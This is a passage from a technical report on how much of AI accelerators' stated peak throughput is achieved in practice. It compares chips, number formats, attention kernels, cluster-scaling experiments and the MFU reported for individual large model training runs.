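| AMD MI300A | FP16 | 981 | 566 | 58% |
| AMD MI300A | BF16 | 981 | 590 | 60% |
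| AMD MI300A | FP8 | 1,961 | 1,080 | 55% |

From the A100 to the GB200, the stated peak grew by a factor of 8.0 and the measured rate by a factor of 5.3. The 5.3 is approximate because the Nvidia tests differ in length and method. The AMD comparison is more reliable because Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran tested both chips in the same way. From the MI250X to the MI300A, the stated FP16 peak grew by a factor of 2.6 and the best measured rate by a factor of 2.1.

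Power is a likely reason for the widening gap. From the A100 to the H100, peak throughput more than tripled, but the power limit rose only from 400 to 700 W. To sustain its maximum clock as easily as the A100, the H100 would have had to use about 45% less energy per FLOP. *Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's blog, also discusses why the gap between peak and achievable throughput has grown on hardware designed for machine learning.

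Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also separated the loss from a lower clock speed from other losses. They first ran matrix instructions in a loop on numbers already in the MI300A's registers, so that nothing had to be fetched from memory. This reached 84% of the FP16 peak, and the lower clock explained the whole shortfall. Multiplying full matrices with AMD's libraries, which also requires moving the data, reached 58%. That figure is favorable because they tried every available kernel in the main library and kept the fastest. The library's own first choice was up to 25% slower.

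Sources disagree about what causes the gap between peak and achieved throughput on AMD's MI300X. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites independent tests in which the chip reached about 620 of its stated 1,307 TFLOP/s in BF16, or 47%, and attributes the shortfall to immature software. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on eight MI300Xs, the lowered clock accounted for more of the gap than any other factor, including idle matrix units, communication and delays in launching kernels. These explanations can both be true, since better software doesn't remove the power limit and may even bring a chip closer to it.

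A good result in multiplication doesn't guarantee fast training. In *Introducing Milabench* (2024), the MI300X roughly matched the H100 in a synthetic 16-bit test, although the MI300X's stated peak is a third higher. It was slower than the H100 at training real models. Comparable independent tests of Google's TPUs are scarce.

### What narrower number formats deliver

Much of the recent growth in stated peaks comes from narrower number formats, and part of that gain is also lost in practice. Pedersen and colleagues timed square matrix multiplications on a GB200 and compared each format with TF32, which has half the peak of BF16. The speedups below are for matrices of at least 4,096 on a side.

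| Format | Speedup implied by stated peaks | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2 | 1.78 |
| FP8 | 4 | 3.27 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 6.10 |

Switching from BF16 to NVFP4 therefore made multiplication 3.4 times as fast, short of the factor of four in the specification. The shortfall shrinks as matrices get larger, and the largest, up to 32,768 on a side for NVFP4, came close to the speedups the specification implies. One cause of the shortfall is that 8- and 4-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so each block of them needs a scaling factor, which the chip must also load. A typical NVFP4 tile needs four times as many blocks of scaling factors as an FP8 tile. The speedups don't show how close any format came to its own peak, because throttling can slow all of them, including the TF32 baseline.

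Low precision speeds up training less than it speeds up multiplication alone. Before each low-precision multiplication, software has to find the scaling factors, round the numbers and pack them, often in different layouts for the forward and backward passes. If separate kernels do this, they have to read and write the data in memory additional times. When Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second in BF16 and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software, a gain of 47%. Custom kernels that combined the conversion with neighboring operations reached 37,900, about twice the BF16 rate. The hardware was the same in all three cases, so half or more of NVFP4's apparent fourfold advantage depended on factors other than peak throughput.

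The MI300A shows the same pattern in FP8. Large multiplications ran almost twice as fast as in FP16, but a training step for a model with 1.48 billion parameters was only 1.15 times as fast as in BF16. In one language model test without fused conversion, a layer ran slower in FP8 than in FP16.

Sparse operations achieve even less of their stated gain. The MI300A's specified peak is twice as high for matrices in which two of every four numbers are zero. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured speedups of 1.57 to 1.84 for individual sparse instructions, short of twofold because the chip ran at a lower clock speed. With AMD's sparse library, sparse multiplication was faster than dense multiplication for only 8 of the 25 matrix shapes they used to build their cost model.

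### Attention kernels

Attention is harder to run near peak than ordinary matrix multiplication because the kernel also has to compute an exponential for every pair of tokens. One matrix multiplication compares the tokens, the exponentials turn the resulting scores into weights, and a second multiplication forms the weighted sums. FlashAttention, a series of widely used kernels, performs these steps tile by tile and keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

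FlashAttention-2, which Tri Dao published in 2023, reached up to 73% of peak on an A100. On the H100 it reached only about 35%, because it didn't use the newer chip's ability to run multiplications and other work at the same time. FlashAttention-3, from 2024, used this ability and reached 75%. Utilization on a new chip can therefore start low and rise for years as software improves.

*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem on Blackwell. A B200's Tensor Cores do twice as much work per cycle as an H100's, but each multiprocessor still computes only 16 exponentials per cycle. For a 128 × 128 tile of scores with a head size of 128, the two matrix multiplications take 2,048 cycles on an H100 and 1,024 on a B200, while the exponentials take 1,024 cycles on both. An H100 can compute the exponentials during the multiplications with time to spare,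 but on a B200 any imperfection in the overlap leaves the Tensor Cores idle.

In the backward pass, the limit is shared memory, a small, fast memory inside each multiprocessor. Its read speed also stayed the same from the H100 to the B200. In the FlashAttention-4 design for pairs of thread blocks, one step needs 2,560 cycles of multiplication and 2,688 cycles of shared-memory traffic.

Zadouri and colleagues compute some of the exponentials with polynomials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. They also skip unnecessary rescaling of intermediate results and keep more data in a new memory next to the Tensor Cores. FlashAttention-4 reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the chip's peak of 2,250, and is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library.

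A later kernel, described in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), replaced all the exponentials in the main loop of the forward pass with a faster approximation, for attention in which tokens can also draw on later tokens. At 1,000 W, this forward pass was 13% faster on average than FlashAttention-4's. In a separate profile at 750 W, the Tensor Cores were active in about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so better scheduling could raise throughput by only about 4% at the same clock speed.

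Nvidia doubled the exponential units' speed in the B300, but 4-bit formats make those units a bottleneck again. At four times the BF16 rate, the multiplications in the example would take 256 cycles on a B200. If the exponential units did all their usual work, attention could reach at most 25% of the 4-bit peak. *Attn-QAT* (2026) found that a fully 4-bit version brought no speedup on the B200, partly because converting the attention weights to 4 bits added work to the step that was already the bottleneck. Only versions that kept the second multiplication in 8 or 16 bits were faster.

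### Whether to divide by an achievable peak

Since no large multiplication can sustain the stated peak, some engineers prefer to compare training runs with the throughput a chip can achieve. AMD publishes such a figure, "Max-Achievable FLOPs", which *Posts by Evan Masters* defines as the highest sustained throughput over a range of matrix sizes. In October 2026, AMD added "Typical Attained FLOPs", measured on a representative set of multiplications chosen before the test so that a single favorable matrix shape can't determine the result.

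This is a better yardstick for an engineer tuning software. A run at 40% MFU on H100s delivers 396 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 54% of the 731 TFLOP/s that the measured clock allows. The 54% figure gives a more realistic idea of how much speed better software could add. The stated clock is still relevant to some workloads. AMD notes that high boost clocks help with small workloads that need quick answers, such as serving a language model to few users at a time.

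However, utilization measured against an achievable peak doesn't show a buyer the full gap between a chip's stated and actual throughput. Suppose a developer reaches 35% of the stated FP16 peak on the MI250X and 29% on the MI300A. Measured against the best multiplication rates in the table, utilization is about 50% on both chips, so the decline no longer appears. An achievable peak also changes with the power limit, the library version, the matrix sizes and even the numbers in the matrices. The stated peak is less realistic, but it is a common basis for comparing chips, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* uses it that way.

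Either denominator gives the right throughput if the percentage is multiplied by the peak it was calculated from. In the H100 example, the 54% was not calculated from the stated 989 TFLOP/s, so multiplying the two would give 535 TFLOP/s and overstate the useful computation by 35%.

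## Controlled experiments on clusters

Most published utilization figures come from runs that differ in chip, cluster size, model and software at once. A few research groups have changed the number or generation of chips while holding the workload fixed or scaling it by a known rule. They found that adding chips lowers utilization when each chip has too little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, but not necessarily when the model grows with the cluster. Moving from the A100 to the H100 cut utilization by roughly 30–45%. Moving from the H100 to 72-GPU Blackwell racks left it about the same, as long as the number format didn't change.

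### Adding GPUs to the same model

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-style models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s in eight-GPU servers. They ran each configuration for 60 steps on sequences of 4,096 tokens and averaged the results over the last 50 steps.

The experiments mainly used fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which developers of many open models use. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the parameters instead of a full copy of the model. It collects the rest of a layer's parameters from the other GPUs shortly before computing with that layer, and after the backward pass it keeps only its own slice of the summed gradients. This saves a lot of memory but adds communication.

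In the weak-scaling test of a 7-billion-parameter model, each GPU processed two sequences (8,192 tokens) per step at every cluster size. Up to 128 GPUs, most of the communication overlapped with computation. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs processed only 10 times as many tokens per second. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 W, so each token took about 50% more energy.

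A shortage of network bandwidth doesn't explain this. The bandwidth calculation for eight-GPU H100 servers gives about 2,475 tokens per GPU as enough to hide the exchange, and these GPUs had more than three times as many. But the calculation leaves out the delay of each message, and FSDP sends many messages. Nvidia's communication library collects the slices by passing them around a ring of GPUs, which takes 2,047 steps with 2,048 GPUs. One layer of this model takes up about 400 MB, so each slice is only 0.2 MB, and the fixed delay per step accounts for much of the time. Fernandez and colleagues measured the library's operations separately on 4 to 512 servers. The bandwidth of the ring operations dropped as they added servers, while the operation that ordinary data parallelism uses, which can run over a tree instead of a ring, lost little bandwidth.

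Tensor parallelism shortens the rings. If four GPUs in a server split each layer, each slice travels around a ring of 512 GPUs instead of 2,048, and the added tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink. At 2,048 GPUs, this kind of split raised throughput by 53% and power by only 30 W per GPU. The same gain in the weak-scaling test, which used the same model, cluster and batch per GPU, would bring throughput per GPU back to within 5% of its level at 128 GPUs. Most of the 37% loss therefore comes from using FSDP alone at a scale that doesn't suit it.

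The strong-scaling test held the batch at 32 sequences and increased the cluster from 2 to 32 servers. This time the researchers used the best combination of parallelism methods they found for each size, but MFU still fell from 40% to below 15%. Using 16 times as many GPUs increased training speed less than sixfold. Each GPU's share of the batch had shrunk from 8,192 tokens to 512, too few to keep it busy while data moved. This is an extreme case, because the whole batch was 131,072 tokens and large training runs often use millions. In a further test on 512 to 2,048 GPUs, meant to resemble real pretraining, MFU fell by more than 30% for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

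*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, found a milder decline on A100s. Increasing the number of servers from 4 to 64 lowered utilization from 53% to 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model, so training ran 14 times as fast on 16 times the hardware.

### Growing the model with the cluster

Narayanan and colleagues got the opposite result in 2021 when they increased model size along with the number of GPUs, from 1.7 billion parameters on 32 A100s to a trillion on 3,072. Across ten configurations, utilization stayed at 43–47% of peak throughput up to 1,536 GPUs, then rose to 52%. These percentages include recomputation. Multiplying them by three-quarters to exclude it gives an MFU of 32–39%.

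Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* makes the same conversion and compares the result with the company's tests of its own chips, on 64 to 2,048 TPUs. When the model grew in proportion to the number of chips, from 32 billion to a trillion parameters, MFU was 45–56%. Google also tested a harder rule, in which the model grew only with the square root of the number of chips, from 18 to 101 billion parameters. This rule follows from research on how to divide computation between parameters and training tokens, and it keeps the training time at about 50 days. MFU was then 44–50%, and Google reports that efficiency still held up as the system grew. The tests used synthetic data and stopped long before the models were fully trained, which shouldn't affect speed much.

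These results differ from those of Fernandez and colleagues mostly because of how much work each GPU does per batch. Narayanan and colleagues called their experiment weak scaling, but the work per GPU didn't stay constant. With 96 times as many GPUs, they trained a model 593 times as large on batches six times as large, so each GPU did 37 times as much arithmetic per batch.

| Experiment | GPUs | Model | Work per GPU and batch | Result |
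|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues, weak scaling | 128 → 2,048 | 7B | constant | throughput per GPU down 37% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, strong scaling | 16 → 256 | 7B | 1/16 | MFU 40% → below 15% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, growing model | 32 → 3,072 | 1.7B → 1,008B | 37 times | MFU about 33% → 39% |
| Narayanan and colleagues, fixed model | 384 → 1,536 | 175B | 1/4 | MFU about 37% → 34% |

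Utilization barely fell in the last row, which is a strong-scaling test. Each GPU still had about 100 times as much arithmetic per batch as a GPU in the 32-server test by Fernandez and colleagues, because the model was 25 times as large and each GPU had four times as many tokens. A larger model also has larger matrices, which the Tensor Cores process more efficiently.

Throughput also depended on how the work was divided. In the same test, Narayanan and colleagues tried ZeRO-3, a relative of FSDP, without tensor or pipeline parallelism. Throughput per GPU fell from 144 to 44 TFLOP/s as the cluster grew from 384 to 1,536 GPUs. They estimated that training would take 74 days with either 768 or 1,536 GPUs, so doubling the number of GPUs saved no time. With ZeRO-3, every GPU has to collect all the parameters however few tokens it processes, so halving its tokens halves the arithmetic but not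 the traffic.

For the same reason, a larger model doesn't necessarily raise utilization under FSDP. Fernandez and colleagues found that utilization fell as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters, because the traffic for collecting parameters grew along with the arithmetic. Tensor and pipeline parallelism instead send activations, and that traffic grows more slowly than the arithmetic as a model gets wider. Longer sequences raised utilization under FSDP because they add arithmetic without adding parameters to collect, but they also change what the model learns from.

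Utilization eventually falls even when the model grows with the cluster. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) tested their training software, AxoNN, on three supercomputers, increasing the model's size in proportion to the number of chips. On Frontier, whose AMD MI250X GPUs each consist of two dies that act as separate devices, they went from 5 billion parameters on 512 dies to 320 billion on 32,768. The share of peak fell slowly from 41% to 36% at 8,192 dies, then faster, to 32% at 16,384 and 22% at 32,768. They attribute the late decline to communication. These figures also count recomputation, so MFU was about a quarter lower throughout.

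### From the A100 to the H100

Fernandez and colleagues compared chip generations by running the same workload on A100s and H100s, each with its best combination of parallelism methods. MFU fell from 59.67% on the A100s to 40.77% on the H100s. Throughput per GPU rose from about 186 to 404 TFLOP/s, a factor of 2.2, while the stated peak rose by a factor of 3.2.

They attribute the decline to communication, because arithmetic sped up more than the links did. NVLink became only 1.5 times as fast and the network between servers twice as fast, so an exchange that had finished during the arithmetic on the A100 now took longer than the arithmetic. Exposed communication, the part that does not overlap with arithmetic, rose by about 13%.

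Two other causes probably contributed. H100s fall further below their stated peak than A100s do, even in plain matrix multiplication. The experiment also used FlashAttention-2, whose share of peak on an H100 is less than half its share on an A100. Attention accounts for about a seventh of the counted FLOPs in a 7-billion-parameter model with sequences of this length, so FlashAttention-2's poor performance on the H100 might explain two to four of the 19 percentage points, and better software could recover that part.

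In a second comparison, Singh and colleagues trained a 40-billion-parameter model on 4,096 A100s of the Perlmutter supercomputer and, separately, on 4,096 H100s of Alps. Both machines have four GPUs and four 25 GB/s network cards per server, so network speed per GPU stayed the same while peak throughput tripled. Achieved throughput rose by a factor of only 1.8, and the share of peak fell from 48.5% to 27.0%, or from about 36% to 20% in MFU.

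Power limits explain little of this decline. Singh and colleagues also divided throughput by the rates each chip can reach in large matrix multiplications, 280 TFLOP/s for the A100 and 813 for the version of the H100 in Alps, and utilization still fell from 54% to 33%. Some of the decline may be due to differences in software. They used model code from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training library, on Perlmutter and code from another library, LitGPT, on Alps, where the underlying software was also newer.

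A third experiment used no model code. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, performed the real communication of a training run but replaced each computation with a pause, whose length they calculated with the roofline model from the chip's stated peak and memory bandwidth. JUPITER, a German supercomputer with H100-class GPUs, achieved about twice the throughput of Leonardo, an Italian one with A100s, although the ratio of their peaks is 3.2. Since the simulated arithmetic ran at full speed, communication must account for most of the gap.

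In all three experiments, the H100 delivered about 1.8 to 2.2 times the A100's throughput, well short of the 3.2-fold increase in peak throughput. The gain was smallest where network speed hadn't increased. Utilization doesn't fall with every new chip generation, though. In a supplementary test, Fernandez and colleagues found that it rose from the V100 to the A100, because the older chip lacked optimized kernels.

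The size of the decline also depends on software that these experiments didn't test. Fernandez and colleagues left out hybrid sharding, which spreads the parameters over a small group of GPUs instead of the whole cluster. Raffi and colleagues used it with groups of eight, and communication took less than 10% of the time. Fernandez and colleagues also didn't use the training systems that leading AI companies tune for months for a particular cluster. Such tuning can matter more than a new chip. *CCL-Bench 1.0* reports that an automated search over settings for an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s reduced the step time to 1.50 seconds with one training framework, TorchTitan, and to 0.44 seconds with another, Megatron-LM, a 3.4-fold difference.

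### Blackwell and 72-GPU racks

Fernandez and colleagues expected that connecting more GPUs with fast links, as in the GB200's 72-GPU racks, would ease the communication problem. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) compares the GB200 with the H100 on two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B.

The Qwen3-235B comparison is the most informative because both runs used 256 GPUs, BF16 and the same sequence length. A GB200 achieved 750 TFLOP/s, 2.3 times the H100's 320. This is close to the 2.5-fold increase in stated peak, and MFU went from 32% to 30%. For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, throughput per GPU rose by a factor of 2.8, more than the peak did. However, the H100 run used 1,024 GPUs and the GB200 run used 256, so part of that gain may come from the smaller cluster.

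The table lists these results alongside those for the A100 and H100. NVIDIA reports throughput rather than MFU, but its figures evidently exclude recomputation, because they imply the same number of FLOPs per token on each chip even though the H100 runs recomputed more. Each MFU is relative to the peak throughput for the format listed in the table.

| Change of chip | Workload | Gain in stated peak | Measured gain | MFU |
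|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 → H100, Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 2 type, BF16 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 60% → 41% |
| A100 → H100, Singh and colleagues | 40B, BF16 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 36% → 20% |
| H100 → GB200, NVIDIA | Qwen3-235B, BF16 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 32% → 30% |
| H100 → GB200, NVIDIA | DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 19% → 21% |
| GB200 → GB300, NVIDIA | Qwen3-235B, FP8 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 18% → 19% |
| GB200 → GB300, NVIDIA | DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 21% → 25% |

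Utilization held up largely because of the rack-scale links. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and Nvidia's engineers spread them over 64 GPUs, four to a GPU. On H100s, those 64 GPUs occupy eight servers, so tokens must cross the slower network to reach their experts and return. With standard software, this exchange would take nearly half of each training step. The engineers used a faster communication library and overlapped the exchange with arithmetic, which requires extra memory. In a GB200 rack, all 64 GPUs are on NVLink and the overlap is unnecessary. The GB200 also has 192 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, which allowed less recomputation and a pipeline of four stages instead of eight.

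Once communication was no longer the main constraint, the CPUs limited training speed. CPUs launch each kernel on the GPU, and a mixture-of-experts model needs many small kernels, which the GB200 finished faster than the CPUs could launch more. The engineers reduced the GPU's idle time between kernels by fusing small kernels and by recording sequences of kernels and launching each sequence as a unit. Matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, so faster Tensor Cores alone help less with mixture-of-experts models.

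Switching the GB200 from BF16 to FP8 doubles its stated peak but raised throughput by only 22–23% in both models. For DeepSeek-V3, MFU relative to the peak of the format in use dropped from 34% to 21%. Qwen3-235B's throughput was 2.9 times as high on the GB200 in FP8 as on the H100 in BF16, although the stated peak is five times as high.

The peak figures, by contrast, understate the GB300's speedup over the GB200. The two chips have the same 8- and 16-bit peaks, but the GB300 trained the two models 6% and 18% faster.

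These are favorable conditions. Nvidia was testing its own products with settings its engineers had tuned, and it forced the routing to send equal numbers of tokens to all experts, which real training only approximates. The comparison also changes the chip, its memory and the size of the NVLink domain together, so it can't isolate the rack's contribution.

A cleaner test would train the same model on the same Blackwell chips in 8-GPU servers and in 72-GPU racks. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes training on B300s in 8-GPU servers, but warns against comparing its results directly with those from 72-GPU racks. The servers also have an unusually fast network, at 800 Gb/s per GPU, which could make methods that communicate between servers look better than they would on slower networks.

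*CCL-Bench 1.0* isolates the effect of NVLink domain size in simulations based on recorded A100 runs. Doubling the number of GPUs that share these fast links cut step time by 54% and 47% for two small training workloads limited by communication. The gain was below 4% for larger workloads on 128 and 256 GPUs, which spent most of their time on arithmetic.

In Raffi and colleagues' communication test, efficiency also fell within a single GB300 rack. With ordinary data parallelism, it dropped to 80–85% at 32 to 64 GPUs, even though all the traffic stayed on NVLink. It remained above 99% on a server with eight A100s. However, the simulated arithmetic ran at the chips' stated peak, which leaves less time to hide communication than there would be in real training.

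### Rubin in MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. NVIDIA (2026) reports that in round v6.1, published in November, Rubin was twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, with 1,024 GPUs of each kind, and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the six other benchmarks. Scaling efficiency stayed above 97% when the Rubin system grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. From Blackwell to Rubin, the stated BF16 peak rose by a factor of 1.6 and the FP8 peak by 3.5, so the measured gains are roughly in line with the BF16 increase but far below the FP8 one. If most of the arithmetic in these runs was in FP8, utilization on Rubin was 40–57% of what it was on the GB300. Some of that shortfall may be temporary, since NVIDIA has already reduced Rubin's times on three benchmarks with newer software, in reruns outside the official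 round.

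## Utilization reported for individual training runs

Developers' reports on their own training runs can cover weeks of work on thousands of chips, while controlled experiments often last only minutes, so the reports show more of what a large run achieves. Reported MFU rose from 21% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 55% for one system in 2024. Figures from 2025 and 2026 range from 8% to 88%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what developers count and which peak throughput they divide by.

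The first four entries in the table come from a comparison in the PaLM paper, for which Google's researchers recalculated the MFU of the three older models. The other entries come from the models' developers. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describe models that Huawei trained on its own Ascend accelerators. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the training speed of an internal Nvidia model. *Neurograf v1* (2026) covers a family of small Romanian language models.

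| Year | Model (active parameters) | Chips | Peak used | Reported figure | Recomputation counted | Attention counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3, 175B | V100s | 16-bit | 21.3% MFU | no | yes |
| 2021 | Gopher, 280B | 4,096 TPU v3 | 16-bit | 32.5% MFU | no | yes |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530B | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 30.2% MFU | no | yes |
| 2022 | PaLM, 540B | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46.2% MFU (57.8% HFU) | no (yes for HFU) | yes |
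| 2024 | MegaScale, 175B | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 16-bit | 55.2% MFU | no | unclear |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 405B | 8,192–16,384 H100 | BF16 | 38–43% MFU | no | probably |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 671B (37B) | 2,048 H800 | BF16 | 39% or 44% MFU | no | half or all pairs |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth, about 2T (288B) | 32,000 GPUs | – | 390 TFLOP/s per GPU | unclear | unclear |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra, 135B | 8,192 Ascend | unclear | over 50% MFU | no | unclear |
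| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718B (39B) | about 6,000 Ascend | unclear | 30.0% MFU | no | unclear |
| 2026 | Beam, 501B (23B) | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% MFU steady, 18% average | no | no |
| 2026 | Nvidia internal model, 2T (130B) | 12,288 GB300 | – | 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU | no | yes |
| 2026 | Hu's Llama-type model in 4 bits, 8B | 32 GB200 | BF16 | 86.3% MFU | no | yes |
| 2026 | Neurograf, 0.56–3.2B | 4 H100 | unclear | 48–52% MFU | no | unclear |

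MFU leaves out recomputation by definition, so in several rows the "no" rests on the label alone.

### What raised utilization until 2024

Most of the early gains came from software. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, reached an MFU of 30.2% on 2,240 A100s. In 2022, Nvidia researchers trained a model of the same size on the same number of A100s and measured an MFU of 42.1% with full activation recomputation and 54.2% with selective recomputation. The run with selective recomputation was 29% faster than the one with full recomputation and did 1.8 times as much useful arithmetic per second as the Megatron-Turing run.

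PaLM's training run had an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU, which also counts recomputed operations, of 57.8%, so about a fifth of the operations its chips executed were recomputation.

Fused attention kernels helped most on long sequences. In the FlashAttention-2 paper, Tri Dao trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on eight A100s. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, the fused kernel raised throughput from 142 to 196 TFLOP/s per GPU (46% to 63% of peak). At 8,192 tokens, it raised throughput from 72 to 220 TFLOP/s (23% to 71%). The 71% figure overstates utilization because Dao counted attention operations for every pair of tokens, although the kernel skips nearly half of the pairs. Counting only the pairs it computes gives about 57%.

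In ByteDance's 2024 paper on its MegaScale training system, overlapping the communication for tensor, pipeline and data parallelism with computation raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5% on 256 GPUs. Computing attention and the feed-forward part of each layer in parallel, which changes the model itself, had already added 4.6 percentage points. The complete system reached 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs, compared with about 41% for Megatron-LM.

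Meta's Llama 3 run on H100s was less efficient by this measure. MFU was 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. It dropped to 38% when Meta lengthened the sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The 38% almost certainly includes attention, which more than doubles the arithmetic per token at that length under the usual formula. MFU calculated without attention could hardly have stayed so high.

### Beam

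Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, mainly in BF16 and without recomputation. Its report explains in unusual detail how it calculated MFU. Reflection estimated the FLOPs per token as six times the active parameters, excluding the input embedding. It also left out attention, which made up about 2% of the FLOPs in pretraining because tokens could not attend to other documents packed into the same sequence. It used a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 figure for a version of the chip called the B300 Max-Q.

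The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists MFU for two stages. Midtraining follows pretraining and uses selected data and longer sequences.

| Stage | MFU | Basis | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 21% | steady state | – |
| Pretraining | 18% | average over executed steps | 77.0% |
| Midtraining, 32K tokens | 13.7% | median | 81.3% |
| Midtraining, 512K tokens | 7.7% | median | 86.1% |

Restarts account for the gap between 21% and 18%. The pretraining run recovered from an interruption 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Half of the recoveries took under 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, but training was still slow at that point. The median time to regain 90% of the usual MFU was 34 minutes, and the median time to regain 95% was 50 minutes. The run crashed again before returning to full speed in 19 cases. Reflection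 calls this slow recovery the "MFU climb" and includes it in average MFU, not in goodput.

The 18% does not account for time in which the run made no lasting progress. Goodput was 77%, so useful arithmetic over the full 21.9 days came to about 18% × 77% = 14% of the BF16 peak. An estimate from the number of training tokens is similar. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 13% of what the chips could have performed at their BF16 peak in that time. Multiplying the peak by the headline 21% would therefore overestimate the computation in this run by about 60%.

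Reflection avoided part of this loss in the last fifth of the steps by relaunching the run with better failure detection, a different checkpoint schedule and other fixes, which raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3%. An earlier fix had raised MFU by replacing a normalization kernel that occupied so many of the GPU's multiprocessors that Nvidia's communication library had to wait for some to become free. The replacement cut the time per step by 10%, so without it a steady-state MFU of 21% would have been about 19%.

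Beam's MFU is low even for a mixture-of-experts model. Such models tend to have lower utilization because their matrix multiplications are smaller and they require more communication. In Nvidia's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3, a GB200 processed 3,298 tokens per second in BF16. Counting FLOPs by Reflection's rule and dividing by 2,250 TFLOP/s gives an MFU of about 33%. The two models have similar ratios of total to active parameters, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference. But Nvidia used 256 GPUs and forced tokens to be spread evenly among the experts, while Reflection used 24 times as many GPUs for a complete run. Beam also has fewer active parameters, and Reflection kept some intermediate results in 32 bits, which adds memory traffic.

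The 21% also applies to only a minority of the GPU time that went into Beam. Reflection's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, roughly twice the GPU time of pretraining. Around four-fifths of those GPUs generated attempts at tasks for the model to learn from, and the rest updated the model.

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar decline across training stages. MFU averaged about 21% in the main stage, peaking at 31%, then fell to 14% with longer sequences and 8% in a stage with more complicated masking. It stayed well below 10% in post-training. The developers used these percentages to estimate the total training computation at 5.7 × 10²² FLOPs and to establish that the model was below the European AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Applying the 21% to every stage would have overstated the total.

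### Huawei's runs on Ascend chips

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, a large dense model, on 8,192 Ascend chips with an MFU of over 50%. The main problem was idle time in the pipeline, because the fixed global batch left few microbatches for each copy of the model. Giving each chip several separate groups of layers cut the share of time spent idle from 30.45% to 6.8%, which alone would raise throughput by about a third. Both shares fit the formula for a pipeline with 8 stages and 16 microbatches, with six groups of layers per chip after the change.

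Pangu Ultra MoE was trained at 30.0% MFU on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9% in a baseline on about 4,000. The paper lists the cumulative gain after the team added each group of techniques, and multiplying each cumulative gain by the baseline MFU gives the MFU at that step.

| Technique added | Cumulative gain | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recomputation, and moving some activations to CPU memory | 15.8% | 21.9% |
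| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Reducing delays caused by the CPUs | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Fused operations | 58.7% | 30.0% |

Work on CPU delays contributed the most, 3.9 percentage points, even though CPUs perform almost none of the counted arithmetic. Nvidia's engineers met the same bottleneck when they trained mixture-of-experts models on GB200s. Huawei also moved experts between chips during training to even out the load, which it credits with a 10% relative gain in MFU. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a further 35% relative increase from refining these techniques on a smaller model. The table can't include a relative gain like this without the starting MFU.

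Huawei's 30% MFU can't be reliably converted into FLOP/s without the peak throughput or the FLOP formula used to calculate it. The run processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 57 TFLOP/s per chip counting only the 39 billion active parameters. At 30% MFU, that implies a peak of about 190 TFLOP/s per chip, and the slower baseline implies almost exactly the same peak. If Huawei also counted attention, the achieved rate and the implied peak were both higher.

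### Which peak to divide by

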